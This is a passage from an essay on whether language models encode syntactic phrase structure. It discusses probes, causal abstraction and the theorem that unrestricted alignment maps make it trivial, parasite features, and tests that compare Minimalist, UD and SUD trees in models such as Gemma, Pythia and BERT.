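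But many of the features that affected the choice were simple word detectors. One responded only to the word "the", which is compatible with both readings. Hanna and Mueller also acknowledge that the features they found do not capture the full mechanism. A mixture of syntactic features and shallow cues could keep both readings open without combining smaller phrases into larger ones.

They also tested whether Gemma reuses its analysis. After a sentence like "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, they asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Gemma answered 71% to 83% of them correctly, depending on the type of sentence. But the features that had influenced its choice of the next word hardly overlapped with those that influenced its answers, and changing the first set had little effect on accuracy. If Gemma had parsed the sentence,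 we would expect it to use the parse here, since the answer depends on who did what. This is fairly strong evidence against a single parse that serves both tasks, at least in a model of this size.

### Tree projections

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, developed a test that needs neither a particular parser nor a trained probe. In a computation that builds phrases strictly from the bottom up, the state for "old men" depends only on those two words. So they calculate a vector for each stretch of words twice, once with the whole sentence available and once with attention to words outside the stretch blocked. They then search for the tree whose stretches have the smallest total difference between the two vectors. The network counts as tree-like if this total is much smaller than for random trees.

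Murty and colleagues trained eight networks, none of them language models, to translate sentences into logical formulas or to carry out instructions on lists. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training, and on two of the three datasets the trees also came to resemble the correct ones. The exception was the only dataset with natural questions, which were about the geography of the United States. When Murty and colleagues trained networks to predict hidden words instead, the match with the correct trees did not improve for any of them. These networks had little training data, so a larger language model might do better.

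The test also conflicts with the search for the inside-outside algorithm. The algorithm's upward pass leaves out a phrase's context, and its downward pass adds it. A network that carried out both passes correctly could therefore look less tree-like in its later layers. A low score would be evidence against a purely bottom-up parser but not against parsing in general.

### From artificial grammars to English

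The experiments with artificial grammars show that a network can learn to encode nearly all the phrases in a text just by predicting the next symbol. *Physics of Language Models* also shows researchers where to look in a model of English, such as at the last word of each phrase. Even for these networks, though, the evidence of parsing comes mainly from probes and attention patterns rather than from interventions on the states that encode phrases.

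The inference from these networks to models of English is much weaker, partly because Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars that are hard to parse. They found that networks with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar drawn from the Penn Treebank, because its sentences are short and neighbouring words are usually enough to identify the phrase they form. If simple cues are enough for most English sentences, a model of English gains less by learning a full parser than a model of the artificial strings does.

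English text also doesn't come from a known grammar. Linguists disagree about whether a phrase structure grammar is even the right kind of description, and the text also depends on what people know and want to say. Parley accepts that the inside-outside algorithm cannot account for all language processing. For example, the small grammar above gives the two analyses of "pregnant women and men" equal probability, as it does for "old men and women", because both use the same rules. A grammar with more symbols could make finer distinctions, but most readers attach "pregnant" to "women" alone because of what they know about pregnancy. A model that predicts English well has to take such knowledge into account, so the proof that the inside-outside algorithm is the best predictor no longer applies.

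## Whether any structure can be mapped onto any network

To claim that a network implements a parser, a researcher has to match the network's states to the parser's and, because activations carry no labels, choose how to match them. If any matching is allowed, every network might implement every algorithm, and saying that a network has phrase structure would mean nothing. Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed, using rocks as an example.

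### Putnam's rock

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states according to fixed rules. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can therefore give its states in each minute a name of their own:

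```
minute        1    2    3    4    5    6    7
rock          s1   s2   s3   s4   s5   s6   s7
automaton     A    B    A    B    A    B    A
```

If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock alternates between A and B, just as the automaton does. The same trick works for any other sequence of states.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must also match what the automaton would do in circumstances that don't arise. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move from state A to B however it got into A, but in slightly different surroundings it might have done something else. If the automaton also has a rule that leads from C to D, something in the rock must correspond to that rule even if the automaton never uses it between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam's construction matches only a trace, the states that the automaton passes through on one run. *Counterfactuals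 cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that every open system implements such a trace over a limited time. Even if that is true, matching a parser's trace on one sentence would not be enough, because a grammar also covers sentences that nobody has uttered yet.

Chalmers uses an example to show that getting the counterfactuals right isn't enough either. One machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we give the first machine a record of all its inputs, and a dial to supply any extra states the mapping needs, we can match each possible record with the state the second machine would be in after the same inputs. Every counterfactual then holds, so by this standard the first machine tests for primes, even though whoever wrote the mapping did all the testing.

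Chalmers's remedy is to divide the algorithm's state into parts, match each part with its own region of the physical system, and require the regions to affect one another as the parts do. False implementations are still possible in principle, but they grow so fast that one with three parts would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps.

This remedy is too strict for neural networks, which spread a feature such as grammatical number over many units that also carry other features. Chalmers himself suspected that requiring separate regions might be too strict. He also showed that the problem returns if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system can determine the value of each part. Research on networks needs a requirement that lets parts share units but rules out such arbitrary mappings.

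### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction is an attempt to provide it. Take a two-step algorithm for agreement:

```
Step 1:  v = the number of the subject phrase
Step 2:  output "are" if v is plural, "is" if v is singular
```

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on both, replace the base's value of v with the source's, and finish the computation for the base. If the base is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The key to the cabinets", v changes from plural to singular and the output changes from "are" to "is".

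Doing the same in a network is a form of activation patching, but first we have to decide which part of an activation corresponds to v. An *alignment map* φ specifies this. It is an invertible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, and we assign some of these numbers to v:

```
1. Save the activations h_base and h_source.
2. Rewrite both as φ(h_base) and φ(h_source).
3. In φ(h_base), replace the numbers for v with those from φ(h_source).
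4. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation, and run the later layers.
```

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under φ if the algorithm and the network give the same output for every pair of base and source. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of pairs on which their outputs match. In practice researchers test only a chosen set of pairs, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) includes this restriction in its definition. Researchers usually find φ by training it to make the outputs match.

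Here is a toy network whose activation has only two numbers. It predicts "are" if their sum is positive and "is" if it is negative:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | 2 | 3 | are |
| The key to the cabinets | −1 | −2 | −3 | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | 3 | 0 | 3 | are |
| The key to the cabinet | −3 | 0 | −3 | is |

Suppose we assign h₁ to v without rewriting anything. Swapping h₁ from the second input into the first gives (−1, 2), which sums to 1. The network still predicts "are", but the algorithm's output is "is", so the swap fails. Fourteen of the 16 possible pairs give the right output, but h₁ is not the number of the subject.

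We now rewrite the activation as u = h₁ + h₂ and w = h₁ − 2h₂, and assign u to v. The first input becomes (3, −3) and the second (−3, 3). Replacing the first input's u with the second's gives (−3, −3), which corresponds to the activation (−3, 0), and the network correctly predicts "is". All 16 swaps now succeed, because u depends only on the subject's number and w only on the number of the last noun.

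This map uses only weighted sums, so it is linear. With a non-linear map, the same network also implements a much stranger algorithm:

```
Step 1:  v = the number of the last noun
Step 2:  if the two nouns have the same number, output the verb for v;
         otherwise output the verb for the opposite number
```

The strange algorithm gives the right verb for all four inputs, but it starts from the wrong noun. We can find it in the network by keeping w, assigning it to v, and reversing the sign of u whenever w is negative. The first input is now (w, u) = (−3, −3) and the second is (3, −3). Swapping w from the second into the first gives (3, −3). Converting this back gives the activation for "The key to the cabinets", and the network predicts "is". The strange algorithm also requires "is", since v is now plural and the first input's nouns differ in number. All 16 swaps succeed again. No linear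 map could do this, because the new variable depends on whether two signs match.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
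- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs match the algorithm's.

The conditions are quite weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

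Because every input has its own activation, φ can act as a lookup table that maps each activation to the value the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, φ⁻¹ has to return an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Constructing φ therefore requires complete information about the algorithm, the activations and the rest of the network. Like Chalmers's map for the prime tester, φ itself performs the computation that we meant to attribute to the system.

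Unlike Putnam's rock, a network matched in this way gives the right outputs under every swap, so requiring the match to hold under counterfactuals doesn't rule it out. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is trivial if we allow every possible map.

Their experiments tested whether such maps can also be learned, comparing linear maps with non-linear ones that were themselves neural networks. The first task was to decide whether the objects in two pairs are the same in both pairs or different in both: (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear maps, the accuracy of swaps in a small trained network was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that this layer no longer keeps the equalities separate. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer of the trained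 network and still above 80% in an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then chooses a name accordingly. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size with 100% accuracy, even though the models' weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained.

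The results for untrained models go further than the theorem because they don't require the network to solve the task. They also make a perfect score with such a map hard to interpret in a trained model, since a model that had learned nothing would get the same score.

For the first task, Sutter and colleagues failed to map one algorithm onto the network. The algorithm copies x₁ and then computes the answer, and accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. They think their non-linear map was too small. So the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it.

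### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. This is partly justified because later layers can easily use a feature that a weighted sum extracts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends linear maps on similar grounds. But the layers also apply non-linear functions, which networks can use to store information in other ways. The paper cites a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues in which small recurrent networks learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, which a linear map cannot separate.

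Researchers disagree about how often language models represent variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding in neural networks strong. They add that linear maps seem right given the results for Pythia, but admit that they cannot give a formal reason for this.

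Linear maps can also find features that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a deliberately absurd algorithm: use "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. Imagine a network in which n is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and g is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The sign of n determines the verb, and nothing in the network uses g. A linear map rewrites the activation as p = g and q = n − g:

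| Input | n | g | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | is |
| The man..., with p from the woman | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | are |

Swapping p also changes n, because the map holds n − g constant. Gender then seems to control the verb, although the connection exists only in the map. They call this a parasite feature. They found one in pythia-1b, a model that handles ordinary agreement well, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two numbers. They found weaker effects with rotations alone, but proved that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

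This example is easy to reject, since the model normally puts "is" after "the woman next to the counter". Their second example passes the same check. An algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might first decide whether to carry a one, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gets such sums right 99.1% of the time. Using a linear map, they found a "carry" variable that changed the answers as the algorithm predicts. But when they removed the variable's two dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random ones. The model may have compensated for the loss, but it doesn't seem to need this variable.

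Parasites can sometimes be recognized by their geometry. In ordinary number agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions where the network predicts "is" and "are". With the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Comparing these directions is a useful check on any claim about syntax, beyond counting successful swaps. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, also from 2026, still takes high interchange intervention accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the algorithm.

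### Limiting complexity and testing new sentences

We could allow non-linear maps but limit their size. In the largest Pythia model, smaller and smaller non-linear maps were enough as training progressed, so the size of the map needed is some evidence about how training organised the activations. But any fixed limit would be mostly a convenience, because there is no obvious reason to allow a four-layer map and reject an eight-layer one. Researchers faced the same difficulty with probes. Control tasks and similar measures helped them compare probes but did not settle which ones to allow.

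Some limit is still desirable because the map should not compute the structure that we want to attribute to the network. Like a powerful enough probe, a map could contain a complete parser of English and build the tree itself from activations that only preserve the words. Its inverse could then turn an altered tree back into an activation that produces the right verb. A numerical limit is a rough way to prevent this.

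Testing the map on new sentences is easier to justify, because a grammar is supposed to apply to sentences nobody has encountered before. It also rules out a map that works by looking up each input. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map did well on new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models, but its accuracy was low when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. A useful test of phrase structure would therefore have to use sentences that differ more from the map's training data, for example ones with new nouns and verbs, or with a phrase nested more deeply than any the map was trained on.

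Geiger and colleagues' reply to the theorem centres on generalisation. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements any algorithm that meets the conditions, since the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But they say that not every such implementation explains much. We usually want to predict what a model will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task.

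This answer is reasonable, but it changes the question from whether a model has phrase structure to whether having it explains anything. Generalisation is also not enough without a limit on the map, because the map with a built-in parser would work for new sentences too by parsing them itself.

### Comparing trained and untrained networks

As with probes, researchers can check whether a map fits a trained network better than an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison and others like it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran so many tests without correcting for chance. An untrained network can serve the same purpose as the salmon, by showing what a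 method finds when there is nothing learned to find. The comparison takes little compute, since a map that fits the trained network better than it fits twenty randomised versions of that network meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The comparison is principled, but it can show that training made a difference without showing that training produced the proposed algorithm. A parasite could probably pass the test, because a model may get its clear signals for gender and number from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the test a low bar, and adds that two incompatible algorithms can both score high. It also suggests other comparisons, such as with partly trained networks or networks in which only some layers have random weights.

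### The map as part of the claim

The claim "This model has the tree for 'The keys to the cabinet are on the table'" is therefore incomplete. It should specify which maps are allowed, where in the network they apply, and which sentences they must work for. A better version would be that a linear map, trained on short sentences, gives a state for each phrase from the activations at its last word, and that swapping these states changes the model's predictions as the tree requires, even in longer sentences with new words. This claim could easily be false, and it is false of a network that only preserves the words in a form from which a large map could compute the tree.

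The attribution is still a factual claim when it includes the map, because once the permitted maps and the test are fixed, whether a suitable map exists is a fact about the network. But researchers should fix both before they see the results. If they try larger and larger maps until the tree fits, then by the theorem we should expect them to succeed whether or not the network builds phrases.

Two researchers who disagree about whether a model has phrase structure may have allowed different maps. One may recover the tree with a non-linear map while the other fails to recover it with a linear one, and both results can be correct. Anyone who denies that a model has phrase structure therefore also has to specify which maps they allowed. If no linear map recovers the tree, the network may lack it or may store it non-linearly. A more complex map can help to decide between these possibilities only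 if it fails to recover the tree from comparable untrained networks.

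## Which of the rival trees a model could be said to have

A researcher who has decided which maps to allow still has to choose which tree to look for. Linguists disagree about the structure of even short clauses, and a probe that recovers one theory's tree from a network doesn't show that a rival theory's tree would fit worse.

### One clause in several theories

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, draws "The moose ate my pumpkin" both as a dependency tree and in the style of generative syntax, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded. Here are simplified versions of both, along with a plain phrase structure:

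```
Phrase structure
[S [NP The moose] [VP ate [NP my pumpkin]]]

Dependencies
ate
├─ moose
│  └─ The
└─ pumpkin
   └─ my

Minimalist (<...> marks a copy that speakers do not pronounce)
[TP [DP The moose] [T' past [vP <the moose> [v' ate [VP <ate> [DP my pumpkin]]]]]]
```

The last tree follows the Minimalist Program, the version of generative syntax that Chomsky has developed since the 1990s. The theory builds a sentence by joining two items at a time. An item already in the structure can join it again higher up, leaving a silent copy in its old place. In this tree, "the moose" starts out beside "ate" and then moves to the front. The past tense (T) has its own node, as does a "light verb" (v) that introduces the eater.

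"Ate my pumpkin" is one phrase in the first of the three trees. It is not a unit in the dependency tree, because the words below "ate" include the subject. In the Minimalist tree, three nested nodes (T', vP and v') are all pronounced "ate my pumpkin". The trees also differ in the head they assign to "the moose". It is "moose" in the dependency tree and "the" in the Minimalist tree, where the phrase is therefore a DP (determiner phrase).

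Kulmizev and Nivre conclude that the different representations are, strictly speaking, not commensurable, because conversion between formats loses information. Kennedy gives a good example. "Do you know who stole the Crown Jewels?" and "Who do you know stole the Crown Jewels?" have exactly the same dependency links, although only the second question presumes that the listener knows who the thief is. No program could recover two different phrase structures from those links alone.

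The basic units of construction grammar are constructions, learned pairings of form and meaning that range from single words to whole sentence patterns. In "She sneezed the napkin off the table", for example, the verb "sneeze" does not normally take an object, so construction grammarians argue that the pattern itself contributes the meaning of making something move. They can accept that "the napkin" is a phrase, but they would object to a rule such as S → NP VP because it leaves out meaning. If a probe finds only how the words are grouped, we can't use its success to decide between this theory and the others.

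### Two dependency standards in 13 languages

Even researchers who agree to use dependency trees have to choose among them. In 2020, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared UD with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). UD links content words directly to each other, while SUD gives more prominence to function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries. In SUD, the running example looks like this:

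```
are
├─ keys
│  ├─ The
│  └─ to
│     └─ cabinet
│        └─ the
└─ on
   └─ table
      └─ the
```

The root is now "are" instead of "table", and it links directly to "keys", which it doesn't in UD. This tree is also slightly taller, with four links on the longest path down from the root, compared with three in UD.

Kulmizev and colleagues trained structural probes on a multilingual BERT and on ELMo in 13 languages, once with UD trees and once with SUD trees, and counted how many words the probes attached to the correct head. The UD probes did better on average, by 3 percentage points in BERT's seventh layer and by 4 points on a weighted average of all its layers. In Italian and Japanese the difference in BERT's best layers was over 10 points. The SUD probes did better in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mostly in BERT's first and last layers.

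The shape of the trees explains much of UD's advantage. SUD trees have an average height of 5.9 links and UD trees 4.2, and the difference is larger in languages that use many prepositions or similar words. UD's advantage was greater in languages where the height difference was larger (correlation 0.82). Full parsers built on BERT scored 89.6% on SUD and 89.9% on UD, so SUD trees are not harder to learn in general.

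Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that the syntactic information in BERT and ELMo fits UD better for most languages, but this advantage may come from the probe. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probe accuracy falls when linked words are far apart in the sentence or deep in the tree. If the probe is worse at recovering deep links, flatter trees like UD's will score better whatever the network contains.

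The SUD treebanks in this study were also converted from the UD ones, so conversion between the two standards is fairly reliable. A network that encodes a labelled UD tree therefore encodes nearly all the information needed to derive the SUD tree. The 4-point difference shows which format is closer to the geometry the probe is designed to detect, but it is weak evidence that BERT has one tree and lacks the other.

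### Raising and control

Kennedy used a dependency probe to study a richer theory of syntax. "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have the same dependency tree. Most generative linguists think the sentences differ in structure, because "want" takes a larger clause than "seem", with an extra layer and a silent subject. A probe that measured only dependency distance should give both sentences the same distances. If the larger clause affects the activations, the words in "to annoy him" should be further from "they" after "wanted" than after "seemed".

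Kennedy tested this on 33,120 sentences with six verbs of each type and eight models, the largest of which had about 1.5 billion parameters. These were the average probe distances:

| Pair of words | Verbs like "want" | Verbs like "seem" |
|---|---|---|
| they – annoy | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they – to | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they – him | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy – him (comparison) | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The comparison pair lies entirely inside the lower clause, so its distance should not change, and it didn't. However, the result for "to" is a problem. The extra layer lies above "to", so it should move "to" away from "they" along with the rest of the clause, but this difference was significant in only two of the eight models when Kennedy analysed them separately.

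Kennedy suggests that "to" behaves differently because it has almost no meaning of its own. This makes it more plausible that the other differences come from meaning. In the sentence with "wanted", "they" do the wanting as well as the annoying, whereas "seemed" adds no second role. Kennedy accepts that this additional role might explain the results, but answers that syntax and semantics are too closely connected to separate completely. That is a reasonable position, but if it is right, the distances are not evidence for a larger clause in particular.

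### Three questions with the same distances

Chen and Chin built on Kennedy's method with a prediction that is harder to explain by other means. They compared three kinds of question:

```
What did she see him eat?         bare (lower verb has neither tense nor "to")
What did she expect him to eat?   infinitival (lower verb has "to")
What did she think he ate?        finite (lower verb has a tense)
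```

According to Chen and Chin, the UD distances are the same in all three. The lower subject ("him" or "he") is one link from the lower verb ("eat" or "ate") and two from "what".

In Minimalist theory the questions differ in their phases. A phase is a part of the structure that closes once it is complete, so later steps of the derivation can reach only its edge. In English, vP is a phase, and so is CP, the layer that completes a finite clause. On its way to the front of the sentence, "what" crosses one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival question and three in the finite one.

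Phase theory restricts what a grammar can do and has no direct implications for distances between activations. Chen and Chin therefore add an assumption, *phase-internal cohesion*: words in the same completed phase have activations that are closer together. In the infinitival question, the edge of a vP separates "him" from "eat", which should move them apart. The finite question has the same vP, but a CP now contains both "he" and "ate". If the CP's pull is the stronger influence, these two words should be closer than in the bare question. Simpler explanations predict something else:

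| Explanation | Finite, compared with bare | Infinitival, compared with bare |
|---|---|---|
| UD distance | No change | No change |
| Number of words in between | No change | Further apart |
| Amount of structure in between | No change or further apart | Further apart |
| Phase-internal cohesion | Closer | Further apart |
| Observed median change in each model | −0.10 to −0.29 | +0.08 to +0.31 |

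Chen and Chin trained structural probes on a UD treebank and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All 13 models showed the reversal, with each effect significant in the predicted direction in most layers. The changes were modest, about 5% to 20% of the typical distances in the bare questions, which were between 2 and 3.

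The distance between "what" and the lower subject also roughly matched the prediction. In all 13 models, it was larger in the finite question than in either of the others. The smaller increase predicted for the infinitival question appeared clearly in only 10.

They then used activation patching to test whether the higher verb causes these differences. They ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" but replaced the activation at "expect" with the activation at "think" from a finite question. The lower clause kept the same words in the same order. The patch should move "him" closer to "eat" and further from "what", and the reverse patch should have the opposite effects. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, and at least one of the two patches worked as predicted in 11 models. The distances typically changed by 0.2 to 0.6, while swapping in another verb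 of the same class changed them by at most 0.17.

Five models did not fit the prediction. In two, the distance from "what" changed in the wrong direction under both patches. In the other three, injecting a finite verb moved "him" further from "eat" instead of closer. Chen and Chin have no explanation for why these models differ. They reported the largest significant effect among up to three neighbouring layers, which makes the prediction somewhat easier to confirm.

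### Whether phases explain the reversal

Chen and Chin call phase cohesion "one possible account" and treat the reversal itself as their main finding. This caution is justified, partly because phase theory does not determine whether the edge of the vP pushes words apart more strongly than the CP pulls them together. The same account could therefore have explained the result if "he" and "ate" had been further apart in the finite question.

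One of Chen and Chin's control experiments shows this flexibility. To rule out an effect of the verb's meaning, they compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" The lower subject and verb were closer in the finite version in all 13 models. But in four models, "he" and "ate" were slightly further apart than the subject and verb of the bare question. Chen and Chin point out that "expect" is not a typical verb for a finite clause. Even so, only the order of the finite and infinitival questions held in every model, and the extra word "to" predicts the same order. The reversal had originally ruled out the extra word as a simpler explanation.

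Another difficulty is that some analyses of "She expected him to eat" treat "him" as the object of "expected" instead of the subject of "eat". The path from "him" to "eat" then passes through "expected" and has two links. If the probe's training treebank annotates infinitival and bare clauses this way, "him" and "eat" are two links apart in those clauses, while "he" and "ate" are only one link apart in the finite question. A probe that had learned only UD distance would then also put "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat".

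Chen and Chin checked their distances with spaCy, an automatic parser, and found that the distance between the lower subject and verb was constant in 98.8% of the sets. They argue that spaCy's scheme agrees with UD on the relevant links. They also removed two verbs, "convince" and "require", because spaCy attached the noun phrase after them to the higher verb. A direct check of how the treebank annotates such sentences would be more convincing, since the probe was trained on the treebank. Attachment can't explain all the results, because it would make "what" and "him" three links apart in the infinitival question and two in the finite one, but the models showed a greater distance in the finite question.

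A more general explanation fits both pairs of words. A finite clause has its own tense and a nominative subject ("he"), and most theories treat it as more complete than an infinitival clause. If the network keeps the words of a finite clause closer together and further from the rest of the sentence, "he" should be close to "ate" and far from "what". Patching in a verb like "think", which usually introduces a finite clause, should have the same effects. The increased distance between "him" and "eat" in the infinitival question might simply come from the word "to". This explanation requires the clause to be a unit in the network, but it doesn't require phases.

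The patching results are compatible with the Minimalist analysis. They show that the states for the lower clause depend on what kind of clause the higher verb takes, even when the lower words stay the same. Other theories also record this difference. Construction grammarians would treat it as part of the verb's pattern, and UD labels clauses differently depending on whether they have their own subject. The structural probe ignores labels, so UD may still capture a distinction that its distances don't reflect.

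Chen and Chin also leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on the structure, since they measured changes in other activations and not in the models' predictions.

### What to say when several trees fit

A cautious response is to attribute only what the rival analyses have in common. For the running example, that is less than one might expect. The table shows which groups of words form a constituent in the phrase structure, or consist of a word and everything below it in the dependency trees:

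| Group of words | Phrase structure | SUD | UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| the keys to the cabinet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| to the cabinet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the cabinet | Yes | Yes | No |
| on the table | Yes | Yes | No |
| the table | Yes | Yes | No |
| are on the table | Yes | No | No |

Only two groups are in all three columns. One is the subject, which matters most for choosing "are", so an agreement experiment could support the attribution without favouring any theory. Chen and Chin's result also supports the finite clause, a unit that nearly every theory accepts. But the shared groups fall well short of phrase structure in the strict sense, because they don't include the verb phrase. There could also be fewer shared groups as we add more theories to the comparison.

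Kennedy hopes that language models might one day help linguists test their theories. But a theory that fits a network well is so far only a good theory of that network. To draw a conclusion about English speakers, we would need evidence that people and the network have reached the same solution, which sceptics about language models dispute. The theories also need to predict activations before researchers look at them. For phases, researchers would estimate the relative strength of the CP and the vP from one set of sentences and use that estimate to predict the distances in another.

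There may also be no fact about which tree a model has, as Quine's problem of grammars that generate the same sentences but group the words differently suggests. For UD and SUD, this seems right, or nearly right. Asking which of the two a network really has may be like asking whether a room is really 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, since a fixed rule converts one to the other. The conclusion is less plausible for theories that disagree about which words form a unit, because they predict different effects when an experimenter edits the unit.

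The verb phrase is a good test case. Take "Ann wrote to Bob, and Cara did too", where "did too" stands for "wrote to Bob". An experimenter could replace the activation at "Bob" with the one at "Dan" from "Eve sang for Dan", then ask the model what Cara did. If the model stores the verb phrase as a unit at its last word and uses it to interpret "did too", it should answer that Cara sang for Dan. If it stores only links between words, the verb's activation is unchanged, so it should answer that Cara wrote to Dan. When asked who else did the same thing, the model should still answer Ann. If it answered Eve, the activation would represent the whole clause, and the test would not isolate the verb phrase.

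Another test concerns silent copies. In the Minimalist analysis of "What did she think Bob said he ate?", "what" leaves a silent copy at the edge of each clause on its way to the front, while a dependency tree links it directly to "ate". Researchers could prevent later words from attending to "what" and see which positions still pass on the information that something is missing after "ate". If these positions were consistently at the edges of clauses, even in sentences of different lengths, that would favour the Minimalist tree. If any word between "what" and "ate" served equally well, the network would be relaying the information in a way that neither theory describes.

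The order in which a model processes words also limits which structures it can use. A left-to-right model chooses "are" before "table" appears, so it can't find the subject by following UD's path from "are" to the subject, which runs through "table". At that moment it could at most use a structure that relates the subject and verb directly, as SUD does, or one in which a verb phrase has yet to follow.

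If these tests consistently favoured one theory's units in new sentences, we could reasonably attribute that theory's tree to the model. If edits worked only for groups that all the theories accept, the cautious attribution would be right. If theories with different groups predicted every edit equally well, we would have no reason to choose between them. The results could also differ within one model, which might handle "did too" with verb phrases and questions with direct links between words. It would then have parts of several trees, and none of the theories would describe all of it.
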